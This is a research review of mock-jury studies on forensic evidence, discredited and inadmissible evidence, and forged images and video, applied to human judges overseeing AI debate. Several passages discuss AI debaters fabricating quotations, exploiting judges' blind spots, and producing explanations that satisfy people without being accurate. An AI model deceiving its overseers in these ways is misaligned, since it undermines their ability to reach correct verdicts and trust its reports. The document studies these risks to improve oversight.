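Many participants who were told that the evidence weakly supported guilt became less convinced of the defendant's guilt. Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. Any likelihood ratio above 1 should raise the odds of guilt, so these participants changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with 411 people, some read evidence that favoured the defendant instead. The effect appeared only when the evidence pointed towards guilt, and mainly when the expert described its strength in words.

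Morrison and colleagues review a follow-up by the same group, in which 64% of participants who read a verbal statement showed the effect, compared with 13% of those who read a number. Showing people the whole verbal scale, so they could see where "weak" stood on it, reduced the 64% to 32%.

Martire and colleagues think the reversals probably occur because jurors expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence and are disappointed by a weak result. This can be sensible reasoning. If a juror thinks an expert would call the evidence weak in 15% of cases where the defendant is guilty and 30% of cases where the defendant is innocent, hearing that the evidence is weak should halve that juror's odds of guilt. Schum and Martin made a similar point about a party who fails to produce a document. But lowering the odds is a mistake if the expert has already taken these expectations into account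 and the evidence really is 4.5 times more probable given guilt. Some of the reversals may also come from online participants who weren't paying attention.

### Why DNA persuades and a shoeprint does not

The two 2013 papers differed in the kind of evidence, how the expert described its strength and how jurors gave their answers. *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) varied all three in one experiment. Its 541 online participants read about a sexual assault in which the victim could not identify the suspect, who had a believable alibi. They first learned that a forensic test had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted to convict. They then had to suppose that the test had linked the suspect to the scene, through either DNA on a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on a waxed floor.

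The expert gave the same figures for DNA and shoeprint matches, but 24.1% of participants voted guilty with a DNA match and 9.9% with a shoeprint match. About half of the participants also estimated the chance of guilt by ticking a box on a scale where each step multiplied the odds by about ten. Their estimates rose by an average of 2.1 steps for DNA and 0.9 for the shoeprint, so they treated the DNA match as multiplying the odds of guilt by roughly 100 and the shoeprint match by roughly 10. The expert's figure was either 100 or a million.

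To test whether participants gave the evidence too little weight, Thompson and Newman asked each of them how likely it was that an innocent man would be incriminated by coincidence, by a laboratory error or by someone planting evidence. They combined the three answers in an extended version of the DNA formula to calculate how much weight the evidence should have had if the participant's doubts were correct. By this standard, participants gave the DNA about the right weight but gave the shoeprint only about a thirtieth of the weight it should have had. Their stated doubts about shoeprints therefore could not explain how little the shoeprint affected their judgments.

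Thompson and Newman suggest that jurors also consider the "credibility" of a type of evidence, meaning how well it fits with their other beliefs. DNA, unlike shoeprints, has a reputation from television and news reports of exonerations. When the expert said that one person in 100 would match the DNA, participants put the chance of a coincidental match at slightly below one in 1,000. For shoeprints, they put the chance higher than the expert had. The researchers did not measure credibility directly, so this explanation remains untested.

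The good result for DNA also depends on the answer scale. The other participants had to state odds in their own words, and most wrote numbers of one or two digits. Their median effective likelihood ratio was 1.5, although their own doubts implied a median of about 98. Thompson and Newman suspect that writing down odds makes people look more cautious than they are. Morrison and colleagues, a team that includes Thompson, now suspect that the scale is the problem, because people may pick a position on it without thinking about the numbers. They recommend asking for odds. In most of the experiments they review, the average effective likelihood ratio was far below the expert's figure, and evidence presented with a likelihood ratio of a million often had a median effective ratio below ten.

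Nobody has settled which measure is better, but both show that people give more weight to DNA than to a shoeprint of the same stated strength.

### How people can give too much weight and too little

People's responses to forensic evidence vary much less than the strength of the evidence does. Morrison and colleagues noticed that jurors seem to treat likelihood ratios as either low or high, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. In one experiment they review, values of 5 and 55 had about the same effect, and so did 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Someone who reacts this way will badly undervalue a match whose likelihood ratio really is 550,000, but could overvalue a match with a large reported ratio if the laboratory makes so many mistakes that the true ratio is only 20.

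Common misunderstandings can also lead people to give a DNA match too much or too little weight. Suppose an expert says that one person in a million would match. Someone who commits the source probability error concludes that, whatever the other evidence, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the DNA came from anyone but the defendant. The defence attorney's fallacy is to decide that the match proves almost nothing because other people would match too. Thompson and Newman asked participants whether statements expressing each error were correct interpretations of the testimony.

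| Statements the participant accepted | Share of participants | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Source probability error only | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Defence attorney's fallacy only | 17.9% | 3.1% |
| Both | 28.1% | 5.3% |
| Neither | 12.2% | 15.2% |

More than a quarter of participants accepted both a wrong statement that exaggerates the evidence and one that dismisses it. These figures may overstate how confused people are, because the wrong statements sounded much like what the expert had said. When researchers infer from people's estimates whether they have confused the two probabilities, the rates are much lower, between 2% and 17% in the two experiments that Morrison and colleagues compare.

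Existing trust also affects how people respond to a disclosed error rate. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020), 897 online participants read testimony from an expert who had compared either fingerprints or recorded voices. Some versions included an error rate or a likelihood ratio. When the likelihood ratio was the same, participants voted guilty more often on fingerprint evidence than on voice evidence. According to a summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, disclosing an error rate changed the weight participants gave the evidence only when the expert had identified a fingerprint.

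A likely reason is that people think fingerprint examiners almost never make mistakes, so they learn something new from an error rate. They may already have expected mistakes from an unfamiliar voice technique. If so, disclosing an error rate lowers excessive trust more easily than it raises trust that is too low. According to the summary, jurors trust new techniques less even when those techniques are more reliable.

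In Garrett and colleagues' study, participants who thought convicting an innocent person was the worst mistake were less likely to vote guilty than those who worried more about freeing a guilty one. The first group also had more doubts about the evidence, so a juror's values may affect how strong the evidence seems as well as how much of it the juror needs to convict.

### Cross-examination and group discussion

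Courts rely on cross-examination to expose weak evidence, much as debate relies on an opponent to do the same. Earlier mock-jury experiments gave conflicting results on whether cross-examination helps jurors recognise poor science. This may be partly because lawyers can attack different things. They often question an expert's qualifications, fees and history of testifying for one side, which are easier to understand than the design of a study.

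Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, compared attacks on an expert with attacks on the expert's research. They put 192 students into 32 juries of six. Each jury heard a recorded trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. An expert for each side described a study on rats. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. The experts had similar credentials and fees, and the researchers varied which side had the better study. Every jury heard lawyers question both experts' credentials and motives, and half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study.

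Jurors who heard about the flaws were more confident in the verdict that the better study supported. After discussing the case, they also rated the two experts' credibility very differently on a scale from 1 (very not credible) to 6 (very credible).

| Cross-examination and expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exposed: better study | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Flaws exposed: weaker study | 4.45 | 3.52 |
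| Credentials only: better study | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Credentials only: weaker study | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Once jurors knew about the flaws, discussion made them trust the weaker expert less and the better expert more. If the cross-examination had just made them suspicious of experts in general, their ratings of both experts would have fallen.

The results for verdicts are less clear. Salerno and colleagues report that discussion improved accuracy when cross-examination had exposed the flaws, but not when it had covered only credentials. After the credentials-only version, jurors who don't enjoy effortful thinking became somewhat less accurate, although the change narrowly missed statistical significance. These findings come from a statistical model that accounts for how much each juror enjoys such thinking. In the raw averages, confidence in the right verdict rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point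 scale under both kinds of cross-examination.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the right verdict. Juries were more likely to do so when the members who already favoured the better expert devoted a larger share of their comments to things like credentials and fees rather than the research. Such comments seem to have made those members more persuasive. But the two experts had similar credentials, so the comments gave no real reason to prefer either one, and someone arguing for the wrong side could presumably use them too. This finding is tentative because there were only 32 juries and no control over what people chose to discuss.

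In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion did little to help the small groups that judged AI debates. Discussion may help only when someone has already given the group a specific flaw to talk about. Other evidence is limited because few mock-juror studies include deliberation, as Wittlin complains in *The Results of Deliberation*.

### Instructions that sharpen judgement or only add suspicion

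A judge can also tell jurors how to assess a kind of evidence. In cases that depend on eyewitnesses, judges in England and Wales have for decades warned juries that such witnesses can be mistaken. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) argues that these warnings are often too superficial, because they state conclusions without enough explanation to overcome jurors' preconceptions about memory. In a 2006 survey, 81% of memory experts but only 30% of laypeople agreed that witnesses sometimes mistake someone they have seen in another situation for the culprit. In a larger American survey, 63% of people but none of the experts mostly or strongly agreed that memory works like a video camera.

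Helm wrote a longer jury direction that explains how false memories arise, and tested it on 411 mock jurors against a basic direction and no direction. The longer direction changed what jurors knew, and helped them apply that knowledge to the facts of the case, more than the basic one did. This is encouraging because applying the knowledge means considering how a particular witness came to remember something.

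Still, a juror who has learned only to distrust eyewitnesses will also discount a bad one. To rule this out, an experimenter has to give the same direction to jurors who hear a reliable witness and jurors who hear an unreliable one. Belief should fall only for the unreliable witness. If it falls equally for both, the direction has changed jurors' response bias but not their ability to tell the witnesses apart. The credibility ratings in Salerno and colleagues' experiment pass this kind of test, but the cross-examination there told jurors exactly what was wrong with one study, whereas general advice about memory leaves them to find the problem themselves.

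People can also differ in bias while being about equally sensitive to quality. *Limited not lazy* (Martire, Growns and colleagues, 2020) combined seven studies in which 746 people rated expert evidence of high or low quality. The 125 who strongly endorsed at least one implausible claim, such as that the Earth is flat, found the expert evidence more persuasive than other people did, whatever its quality. Both groups found the high-quality evidence more persuasive than the low-quality evidence, and the researchers detected no difference in how well the groups told the two apart. With so few believers in implausible claims, they could have missed a modest difference.

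Teaching people what a likelihood ratio means has had little success. In an experiment that Morrison and colleagues review, only 7 of 232 people who watched an expert explain the idea on video then changed their odds by the amount the expert's likelihood ratio required, compared with 2 of 272 who didn't see the explanation. These counts exclude people whose answers could have been right by accident. Participants gave the evidence more weight when they thought better of the testimony, so some may have adjusted the expert's figure on purpose.

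### Explanations that satisfy

Jurors who can't check the science may rely on how good the explanation feels. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,853 mock jurors read an expert's testimony about DNA left by touch. Across the experiments, the researchers varied the expert's degree (doctorate or bachelor's), the expert's gender, and whether the expert had personally handled the evidence. They also asked jurors how satisfying they found the explanation, and in the third experiment they varied the confidence, clarity and fluency of the testimony.

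None of the expert's characteristics had a consistent effect on verdicts. Jurors' satisfaction with the explanation was the only consistent predictor of how expert they thought the witness was, and jurors who thought the witness more expert were more likely to reach the verdict the testimony supported. The influence may run partly in the other direction, because jurors already convinced of guilt may find an explanation of the evidence against the defendant more satisfying.

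Gittings and colleagues consider it reasonable for jurors to value a good explanation, and lawyers can use the result by hiring experts who communicate well. The result is more worrying for AI oversight. They define satisfaction as a subjective belief that an explanation is good, whether or not a specialist would agree, so an AI system could learn to satisfy people without becoming more accurate. Telling the human judge about the system's poor record might not undo the effect of a fluent explanation.

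### What a known fabrication rate might do to a judge

Jurors in these experiments were not told how often a source deliberately invents evidence. Applying the results to a judge who knows that a debater makes up a quotation one time in twenty therefore means extrapolating from accidental error to strategic fabrication, and from one item of testimony to an ongoing argument.

The judge will probably reduce the weight of striking and modest lines too evenly to allow for the risk of invention. In the earlier calculations, a 5% risk reduced the weight of a striking line from 900 to about 18, but that of a modest line only from 4 to about 3. A judge who reduces both by a similar amount will overvalue the striking line and undervalue the modest one. Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson's jurors overvalued a match in this situation, when a false report was much more likely than a coincidence. If judges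 behave more like Martire and colleagues' participants, they may undervalue even the striking line. It is therefore safer to predict that judges' weights will vary too little than to predict that they will be too high or too low.

The judge's existing view of AI systems should matter as much as the 5% figure. A judge who trusted the debater completely may become more careful after hearing it. One who assumed that AI systems constantly make things up should trust the debater more, but the voice comparison results suggest that the figure could have little effect. Disclosure can even backfire, as Nance and Morris found that disclosing large laboratory error rates, if anything, made jurors more willing to convict.

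A weak but genuine quotation might also count against the debater who offers it. Debaters have read the whole story and want to win, so the judge expects their best evidence and may infer from a weak quotation that nothing better exists. Sometimes the judge will be right. But if an honest debater has a true answer and only indirect support for it, quoting that support would hurt their case.

Thompson and Newman's participants also thought laboratory error and planted evidence were less likely when the match was more impressive, even though the expert had said that the figure covered only the chance of a coincidental match. The effect was small, but a debate judge who made the same mistake would be least suspicious of the most damning quotations, which a dishonest debater has the most reason to invent.

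## Experiments on evidence that is later discredited or excluded

Suppose the judge reads the quote "The gauge had read empty since Tuesday" and starts to believe that the air was running out. The opponent then shows that the line isn't in the story. The judge now has to undo whatever belief the line produced and decide whether to keep trusting the other claims made by the debater who quoted it.

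An experimenter can track this by asking the judge how probable the claim is before the fabricated line, after it, and again after it is exposed. If belief stays above its starting point, the fabrication is still influencing the judge. If it ends up lower, the judge may have begun to doubt the debater's other evidence too. These effects can cancel out in the same person, so a judge whose belief returns exactly to its starting point may still be swayed by the fake line and unfairly suspicious of a real one. To detect this, the experimenter has to ask about each item separately.

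Lagnado and Harvey (2008), in *The impact of discredited evidence*, examined whether the order of the items of evidence matters and whether it matters if they come from the same source. Experiments on order in legal judgements have given mixed results. Qiao and Lagnado suggest in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that this may be because some experimenters ask for a judgement after every item and others only at the end.

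### What a retracted item leaves behind

People can keep relying on information after it has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment, in which people read 10 to 15 short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. When asked about the fire afterwards, people still rely on the withdrawn cause, even when they demonstrably remember the correction. The correction reduces this reliance, but as *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes, often not to the level of people who never read the false cause.

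One explanation is that readers build a mental model of what happened and only partly update it when some of the information is retracted. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested this on 435 people who read a fictitious news report. They varied how credible the original informant was, how credible the person retracting the information was, and whether readers learned of their credibility beforehand. They present their results as evidence for this partial updating.

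Discredited evidence may also keep some of its influence by changing how a judge interprets other evidence. *Justice at Risk?* reviews experiments in which people who knew of incriminating DNA evidence found a later eyewitness identification stronger than they otherwise would have. The researchers call this a bias snowball. Similarly, a judge who believes the gauge line may read the captain's next ambiguous remark as worry about air. Striking out the gauge line doesn't automatically change that reading, and the judge may not notice that the two were connected. On this account, a fabrication does more damage early in a debate than late.

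Fake evidence may influence people even when they know from the start that it is fake. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched an AI-generated video of someone appearing to admit guilt. A warning reduced the video's effect, but the video still raised belief in the person's guilt among viewers who had seen a specific warning and said they believed the warning.

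### When doubt spreads to other evidence

In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus reported an experiment in which participants read trial summaries with either a credible or a discredited eyewitness for the prosecution. Almost as many voted guilty when the eyewitness was discredited, according to Kennedy and Haygood's *The Discrediting Effect in Eyewitness Testimony* (1992).

Lavis and Brewer, in *Effects of a Proven Error on Evaluations of Witness Testimony*, found that a single proven inaccuracy made observers doubt the rest of the same witness's testimony, partly by making the witness seem dishonest or forgetful. They also found some evidence that errors about less important details spread more doubt. This may be because people think a witness who gets small things wrong will get anything wrong, or because a trivial error looks careless. Lavis and Brewer warn lawyers that drawing attention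 to an isolated mistake can suggest a much wider problem than there is.

An implausible statement may not make people doubt a witness's other statements in the way that a known error does. The mock jurors in *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* (2016) read a six-year-old girl's allegation of abuse against a school janitor. Some also read one or two further allegations from her that were less plausible. The researchers expected the extra allegations to reduce belief in her, but the allegations did not have that effect. Jurors can still believe an implausible statement that nobody has disproved, whereas Lavis and Brewer's observers knew that the witness had been wrong.

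This difference matters for debate because an opponent can make a quotation look doubtful without proving anything. Doubt might spread much further when the judge can see that a line is missing from the story than when the opponent only claims it is. Nobody seems to have compared the two cases directly.

An honest debater may also be falsely accused of fabrication and later cleared. In two studies reported in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, people's attitude to a researcher recovered after they learned that an accusation was false, to about the level of people who had never heard it. *Did he or didn't he?* found only mixed evidence that retracted claims about a man called John, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, continued to affect people's impressions of him. Clearing a debater may therefore work better than retracting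 a claim about the story, but the debater has to be cleared before the verdict. In a short debate, the accused side may have to use its few hundred characters to defend itself.

### Telling jurors to ignore what they heard

Judges often exclude evidence after the jury has heard it, and then tell jurors to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence was excluded.

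Single experiments can differ from this overall picture. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial. Inadmissible evidence made them less likely to convict when it favored acquittal, but had no significant effect when it favored conviction. It also made no difference whether the judge stressed the defendant's rights or the importance of an accurate verdict.

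*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) discusses two popular theories of why jurors don't follow a judge's instruction to ignore evidence. One is that trying to suppress a thought while mentally busy makes a person more sensitive to it. The other is that people resent having their freedom restricted and pay more attention to whatever the judge has forbidden. The paper also describes a 1950s experiment in which mock jurors told to ignore a defendant's insurance awarded more money than those who heard about the insurance without any objection.

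A simpler possibility is that jurors often have good reason to think the evidence is true. An illegal wiretap may record a genuine confession. Courts exclude it to protect people's rights and discourage illegal searches, and a juror who ignores it will, if anything, be less likely to reach the factually correct verdict. If the recording is inaudible or the transcript unreliable, ignoring it should make the juror more accurate. Sandberg and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers that compared these two situations. Mock jurors convicted more often when the judge excluded a wiretap because the police obtained it illegally than when the judge excluded it as unreliable. Although the jurors in the first case disobeyed the judge, they were also distinguishing useful evidence from useless evidence.

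Most exclusions in AI oversight will be for unreliability, as when a quotation is fabricated. The Kassin and Sommers result is therefore more encouraging for debate than the general failure of instructions to disregard evidence. Procedural exclusions could still come up. If a debater exceeds the limit on quoted text, the rules might require the judge to ignore the extra sentence even though it is in the story. The judge would probably use it anyway, which might improve the verdict but would give debaters a reason to break the limit.

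Steblay and colleagues found that when lawyers object to evidence and the judge admits it anyway, the failed objection makes the evidence stand out, and the evidence has a significant effect on verdicts. In a debate, an opponent who challenges the gauge line and loses may likewise leave the judge more impressed by it than if nobody had objected. The judge is right to give the line more weight if the challenge led someone to check the story and find the line there, but not if software had already marked it as genuine, because the judge then learned nothing new.

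### Testing four remedies together

Sandberg and colleagues tried to find a combination of remedies that works better than the judge's instruction alone. They used the multiphase optimization strategy, a method from public health in which researchers first test many possible parts of a treatment at once and then compare the best combination with normal practice.

Their participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old criminal conviction. In the first study, with 322 people, everyone read the judge's instruction to disregard it, and the researchers added or left out each of four remedies:

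- The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had brought up the conviction, suggesting that its case was weak.
- The judge explained that the conviction was too old to be very relevant.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

The four remedies made sixteen combinations. No single remedy, pair or set of three had a significant effect. The only significant result was the interaction of all four (*p* = 0.03). The rate of not-guilty verdicts was 48% with no remedies and 60% with all four. The researchers tested fifteen effects without correcting for the number of tests. Even if no remedy did anything, there would be about a 54% chance that at least one of fifteen independent tests came out significant at the 5% level. The not-guilty rate was 62% with the three remedies other than the judge's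 explanation, so it isn't clear that the explanation helped.

The second study put 624 new participants into four groups.

| What participants read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 43.5% |
| Inadmissible evidence, no objection | 44.7% |
| Inadmissible evidence and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The same instruction and all four remedies | 37.2% |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.37). In a planned comparison, the last two groups differed significantly on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.049), which counts a difference only in the predicted direction, but not on a two-tailed test (*p* = 0.098).

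A bigger problem is that participants who read about the old conviction without any objection convicted at almost the same rate as those who never heard of it, so there was almost no bias for the remedies to remove. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that conviction rates varied surprisingly little. They suggest that an old conviction may not have been persuasive enough, that some participants misunderstood what they were deciding, and that reading a short case online poorly simulates a trial. The average participant spent about eight minutes on the second study, which had no attention checks.

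The group with all four remedies also convicted less often than the group that never saw the evidence. That gap could easily be chance. If it is real, the remedies did more than help people ignore one item, and may have made them doubt the prosecution's whole case. The lawyer's speech is the most likely cause, because it attacked the prosecution's motives and called its case weak. Sandberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of suspicion returned verdicts to about the level of jurors who had never heard the evidence. A debate judge will hear such attacks from the opponent anyway. They may well reduce false acceptance, but a debater can just as easily attack the motives of an opponent who quotes honestly.

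### Doctored video of one's own actions

Fabricated evidence can also change what other people say. Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, filmed students playing a computer quiz in which they gambled with fake money. A green tick on the screen meant they should take money from the bank, and a red cross meant they should return it. Between sessions, the researchers replaced a tick with a cross in the film, so that an innocent student appeared to take money after a wrong answer. An experimenter then accused each student of doing this. Half saw the doctored clip, and the other half only heard that a video existed.

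All 30 students in the first experiment signed a confession. To find out whether they believed it, another researcher posed as a fellow participant, chatted with them in a waiting room and secretly recorded what they said. Of those who had seen the clip, 67% spoke as if they had certainly taken the money, compared with 60% of those who had only heard about it. The second experiment accused 30 other students of taking the money three times, which was harder to believe. Of those who saw the clip, 73% fully accepted their guilt, compared with 13% of those who were only told about it. One student told the undercover researcher that the video was "proof".

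The groups were small and every accusation mentioned video, so the experiments can't show how much of the confessing came from the fake evidence. The act could also have been an honest mistake, which is easier to accept than a serious crime. The difference between seeing the video and only hearing about it is better supported, at least for the less plausible accusation.

A fabrication of this kind creates a second piece of evidence, the confession, which may stay in the record after someone exposes the clip as fake. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes a similar risk for alibi witnesses. Learning of incriminating evidence can weaken or contaminate their memory, and repeating the interview cannot undo the damage. An overseer who discovers a forged record therefore has to ask which other people saw it before they gave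 their statements.

Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, tested the effect of telling people that video evidence was fake. Twenty people copied simple actions such as saluting or rubbing a table. Two days later they watched a video with doctored clips suggesting they had performed two actions that they had not. About four hours after that, the researchers told them which clips were fake. Participants rated their belief and their memory on eight-point scales before and after this disclosure.

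| Type of action | Belief before | Belief after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Suggested by a fake clip | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Never performed or suggested | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

Belief in the fake actions fell to the level of actions that nobody had suggested. Memory of them fell too, but stayed higher, so some people could still picture themselves doing something they now knew they hadn't done. Belief in the real actions also dropped a little. Clark and colleagues think this was probably ordinary fading over a few hours. But everyone was told about the fake clips, so the experiment can't rule out that this made people doubt the real ones.

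Exposure doesn't always restore belief so completely. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues that implanted false childhood memories through repeated, highly suggestive interviews. After the researchers explained how false memories can arise, the share of participants reporting one fell from 56% to 23%, but around 60% still accepted that the event had happened. Their parents had supposedly reported the event, which may have made it hard to reject. Clark and colleagues' disclosure was much more specific, since it identified the fake clips. A debate judge should likewise do better when told exactly which words are missing from the story than when told that the debater is sometimes unreliable.

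### What should happen when a debater is caught

These experiments suggest that exposing a fabricated quotation will usually greatly reduce its influence, but not always remove it. More influence should remain if the quotation came early and shaped how the judge read everything after it. The judge will probably also trust the caught debater's genuine quotations less. It is hard to predict whether this loss of trust will outweigh the fabrication's remaining influence, and similarly hard to predict the effect of corrections after a conversation with a deceptive AI.

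How much a judge should distrust other quotations after one is exposed as fabricated depends on which debaters fabricate. In the earlier calculations, a 5% risk of fabrication made an unverified quotation worth about 18. If every debater fabricates at this rate, independently for each quotation, one exposed fabrication gives the judge no information about the next quotation on a different point, which is still worth about 18. If one debater in twenty does all the fabricating, as in the earlier example, the exposed fabrication identifies that debater, and their other unverified quotations are worth nothing.

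The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that, when there is nothing to quote, 90% of debaters invent a line 1% of the time and the other 10% do so 41% of the time. The average is still 5%. After one proven fabrication, there is an 82% chance that the debater is in the group that fabricates often, and the value of another unverified quotation from them falls from 18 to about 2.8. It is therefore rational for a judge to become much more suspicious of this debater. Lavis and Brewer's observers similarly wondered whether a witness was dishonest or forgetful, although forgetfulness can also affect more than one statement.

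A judge would be wrong to extend the same distrust to a quotation that software had found in the story, because its authenticity doesn't depend on the debater's honesty, though the judge may reasonably wonder what the debater left out. Evidence from an independent source should keep its weight too. *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) provides a way to map how pieces of evidence are connected and calculate how those connections affect each hypothesis. In debate, the two sides can be connected in a way that they usually aren't in a courtroom. If both debaters are copies of the same model, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, a judge who catches one inventing a line also has reason to check the other's quotations more carefully.

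An exposed fabrication is also evidence about the answer. In the earlier model, a debater invents a line only when the story has no real one, and when the claim is true, the story has a real one 90% of the time. A proven fabrication is therefore about ten times more probable if the claim is false. A judge who started at even odds should end up at about 10 to 1 against the claim, so merely returning to even odds is not enough of a correction. But if the same debater has also quoted a separate, verified line with a likelihood ratio of 900, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are about 90 to 1 in the debater's favour. A judge who then votes against the debater for lying will almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

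## Experiments and court cases on forged recordings and documents

In the experiments on discredited evidence, participants were told which item was false. An overseer often has to judge this from the item itself. Researchers have tested this skill mostly with photographs and video, which AI has made easy to forge. People generally do somewhat better than chance, but they also reject a good deal of genuine material. Confirmed AI forgeries are still rare in court, but some parties have already tried to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

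### Recognising synthetic photographs

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested people on the kind of photograph used to settle small disputes, such as a picture of a dented car, spoiled food or a shop receipt. The researchers collected 200 genuine photographs and had an AI model write a description of each. Six image generators used these descriptions to make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, each judged 10 genuine and 10 synthetic images after learning that some might be AI-generated.

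Participants rejected 35.8% of the genuine images and accepted 34.6% of the synthetic ones, excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure". In signal detection terms, they had a *d′* of about 0.8 and almost no response bias. The fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, presumably because people spent longer on the images they couldn't work out.

Detection depended heavily on the generator. Participants caught 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a rate Tan and colleagues describe as no better than a coin flip. But participants were slightly better than chance at telling Gemini images from genuine ones, with a *d′* of about 0.3. They called 48.5% of the Gemini images fake but only 35.8% of the genuine ones, whereas someone who was guessing would call both fake equally often.

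The researchers also gave all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models and three purpose-built detectors.

| Who judged | Genuine images rejected | Synthetic images accepted | Accepted from the hardest generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35.8% | 34.6% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 42.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 46.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0% | 67.6% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 67.8% | 98.5% |
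| Best purpose-built detector | 2.5% or less | 90.8% | 89.0% |

In this test, an AI model's verdict of "synthetic" is strong evidence of fabrication, because no model gave it to a genuine image. A verdict of "real" is weak evidence of authenticity, because it is on average only about 1.8 times as likely for a genuine image as for a synthetic one, and hardly more likely at all if the forger used the best generator. An overseer who treats a detector's verdict of "real" as proof of authenticity would be making a serious mistake.

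Most of the models could tell synthetic images from genuine ones better than their verdicts suggest, but they called an image fake only when the evidence was very strong. When the researchers combined each verdict with the model's stated confidence into a single score, the best model ranked a synthetic image as more likely to be fake than a genuine one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Using several models together adds only limited benefit because they often miss the same images. All four missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images, whereas four models with the same average success rate but independent errors would all miss only about 10%.

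People made different mistakes from the models, partly because they thought about what the picture showed. One synthetic image showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, but a participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. Still, most people and most models were wrong on 15.2% of the images.

Of the items in this test, receipts are the most similar to the records an auditor reads, and people were far too suspicious of them. They rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts, more than in any other category, and accepted 29.1% of the synthetic ones. For pictures of damaged electronics, they rejected 31.2% of the genuine images and accepted 43.1% of the fakes. In their written explanations, people who rejected a genuine receipt pointed to creases, warping and uneven print, which are normal on thermal paper.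 People might also distrust a genuine log with a missing entry or an odd timestamp, though this study didn't test logs.

These rates are for images judged on their own. An insurer would usually also know the customer's history, and a court would hear testimony about where the picture came from. But the participants knew to look for fakes, and half the images they saw were fake, which is unusual outside an experiment. The generators date from late 2025 and early 2026, so today's forgeries are probably harder to spot.

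### Recognising manipulated video

People did better with videos of famous people. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 104 short, silent clips each and told them nothing about deepfakes until afterwards. Before each set of clips, the researchers told participants whom the clips were supposed to show, such as Barack Obama. After each clip, participants said whether it showed that person, and the researchers counted a yes as accepting the clip as authentic. Participants were right 80.8% of the time, accepting 26.7% of the manipulated clips and rejecting 11.8% of the genuine ones.

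The manipulated clips in these figures include unaltered footage of lookalikes, which participants rejected 92% of the time. Excluding the lookalikes, participants accepted 29.6% of the deepfakes and rejected 13.3% of the genuine clips, which gives a *d′* of about 1.6. That is twice the figure for the photographs, but the tasks are hard to compare because a viewer can answer no when the face looks slightly wrong for Obama, without suspecting that anyone altered the video.

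Familiarity seems mostly to have made participants in Arisoy and colleagues' study readier to accept a clip as genuine. They accepted 31.9% of the deepfakes of celebrities and 20.4% of the deepfakes of actors they had just met on screen, but they also accepted 90% of the genuine clips of celebrities and 72% of those of the actors. Arisoy and colleagues conclude from the deepfake figures that familiarity gave no protection. Participants' ability to tell genuine clips from fakes (*d′*) was if anything a little higher for the celebrities (about 1.8, against 1.4 for the actors), though with 24 participants the difference may be chance.

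The researchers also recorded brain activity and eye movements, in case people register a forgery without being aware of it. They found no reliable difference between genuine and deepfake clips in either measure, though with only 20 usable brain recordings they could have missed a small one. Participants did look longer at clips they judged to be fake, whether or not they were right. A system that tracked an overseer's gaze might therefore detect suspicion rather than forgery.

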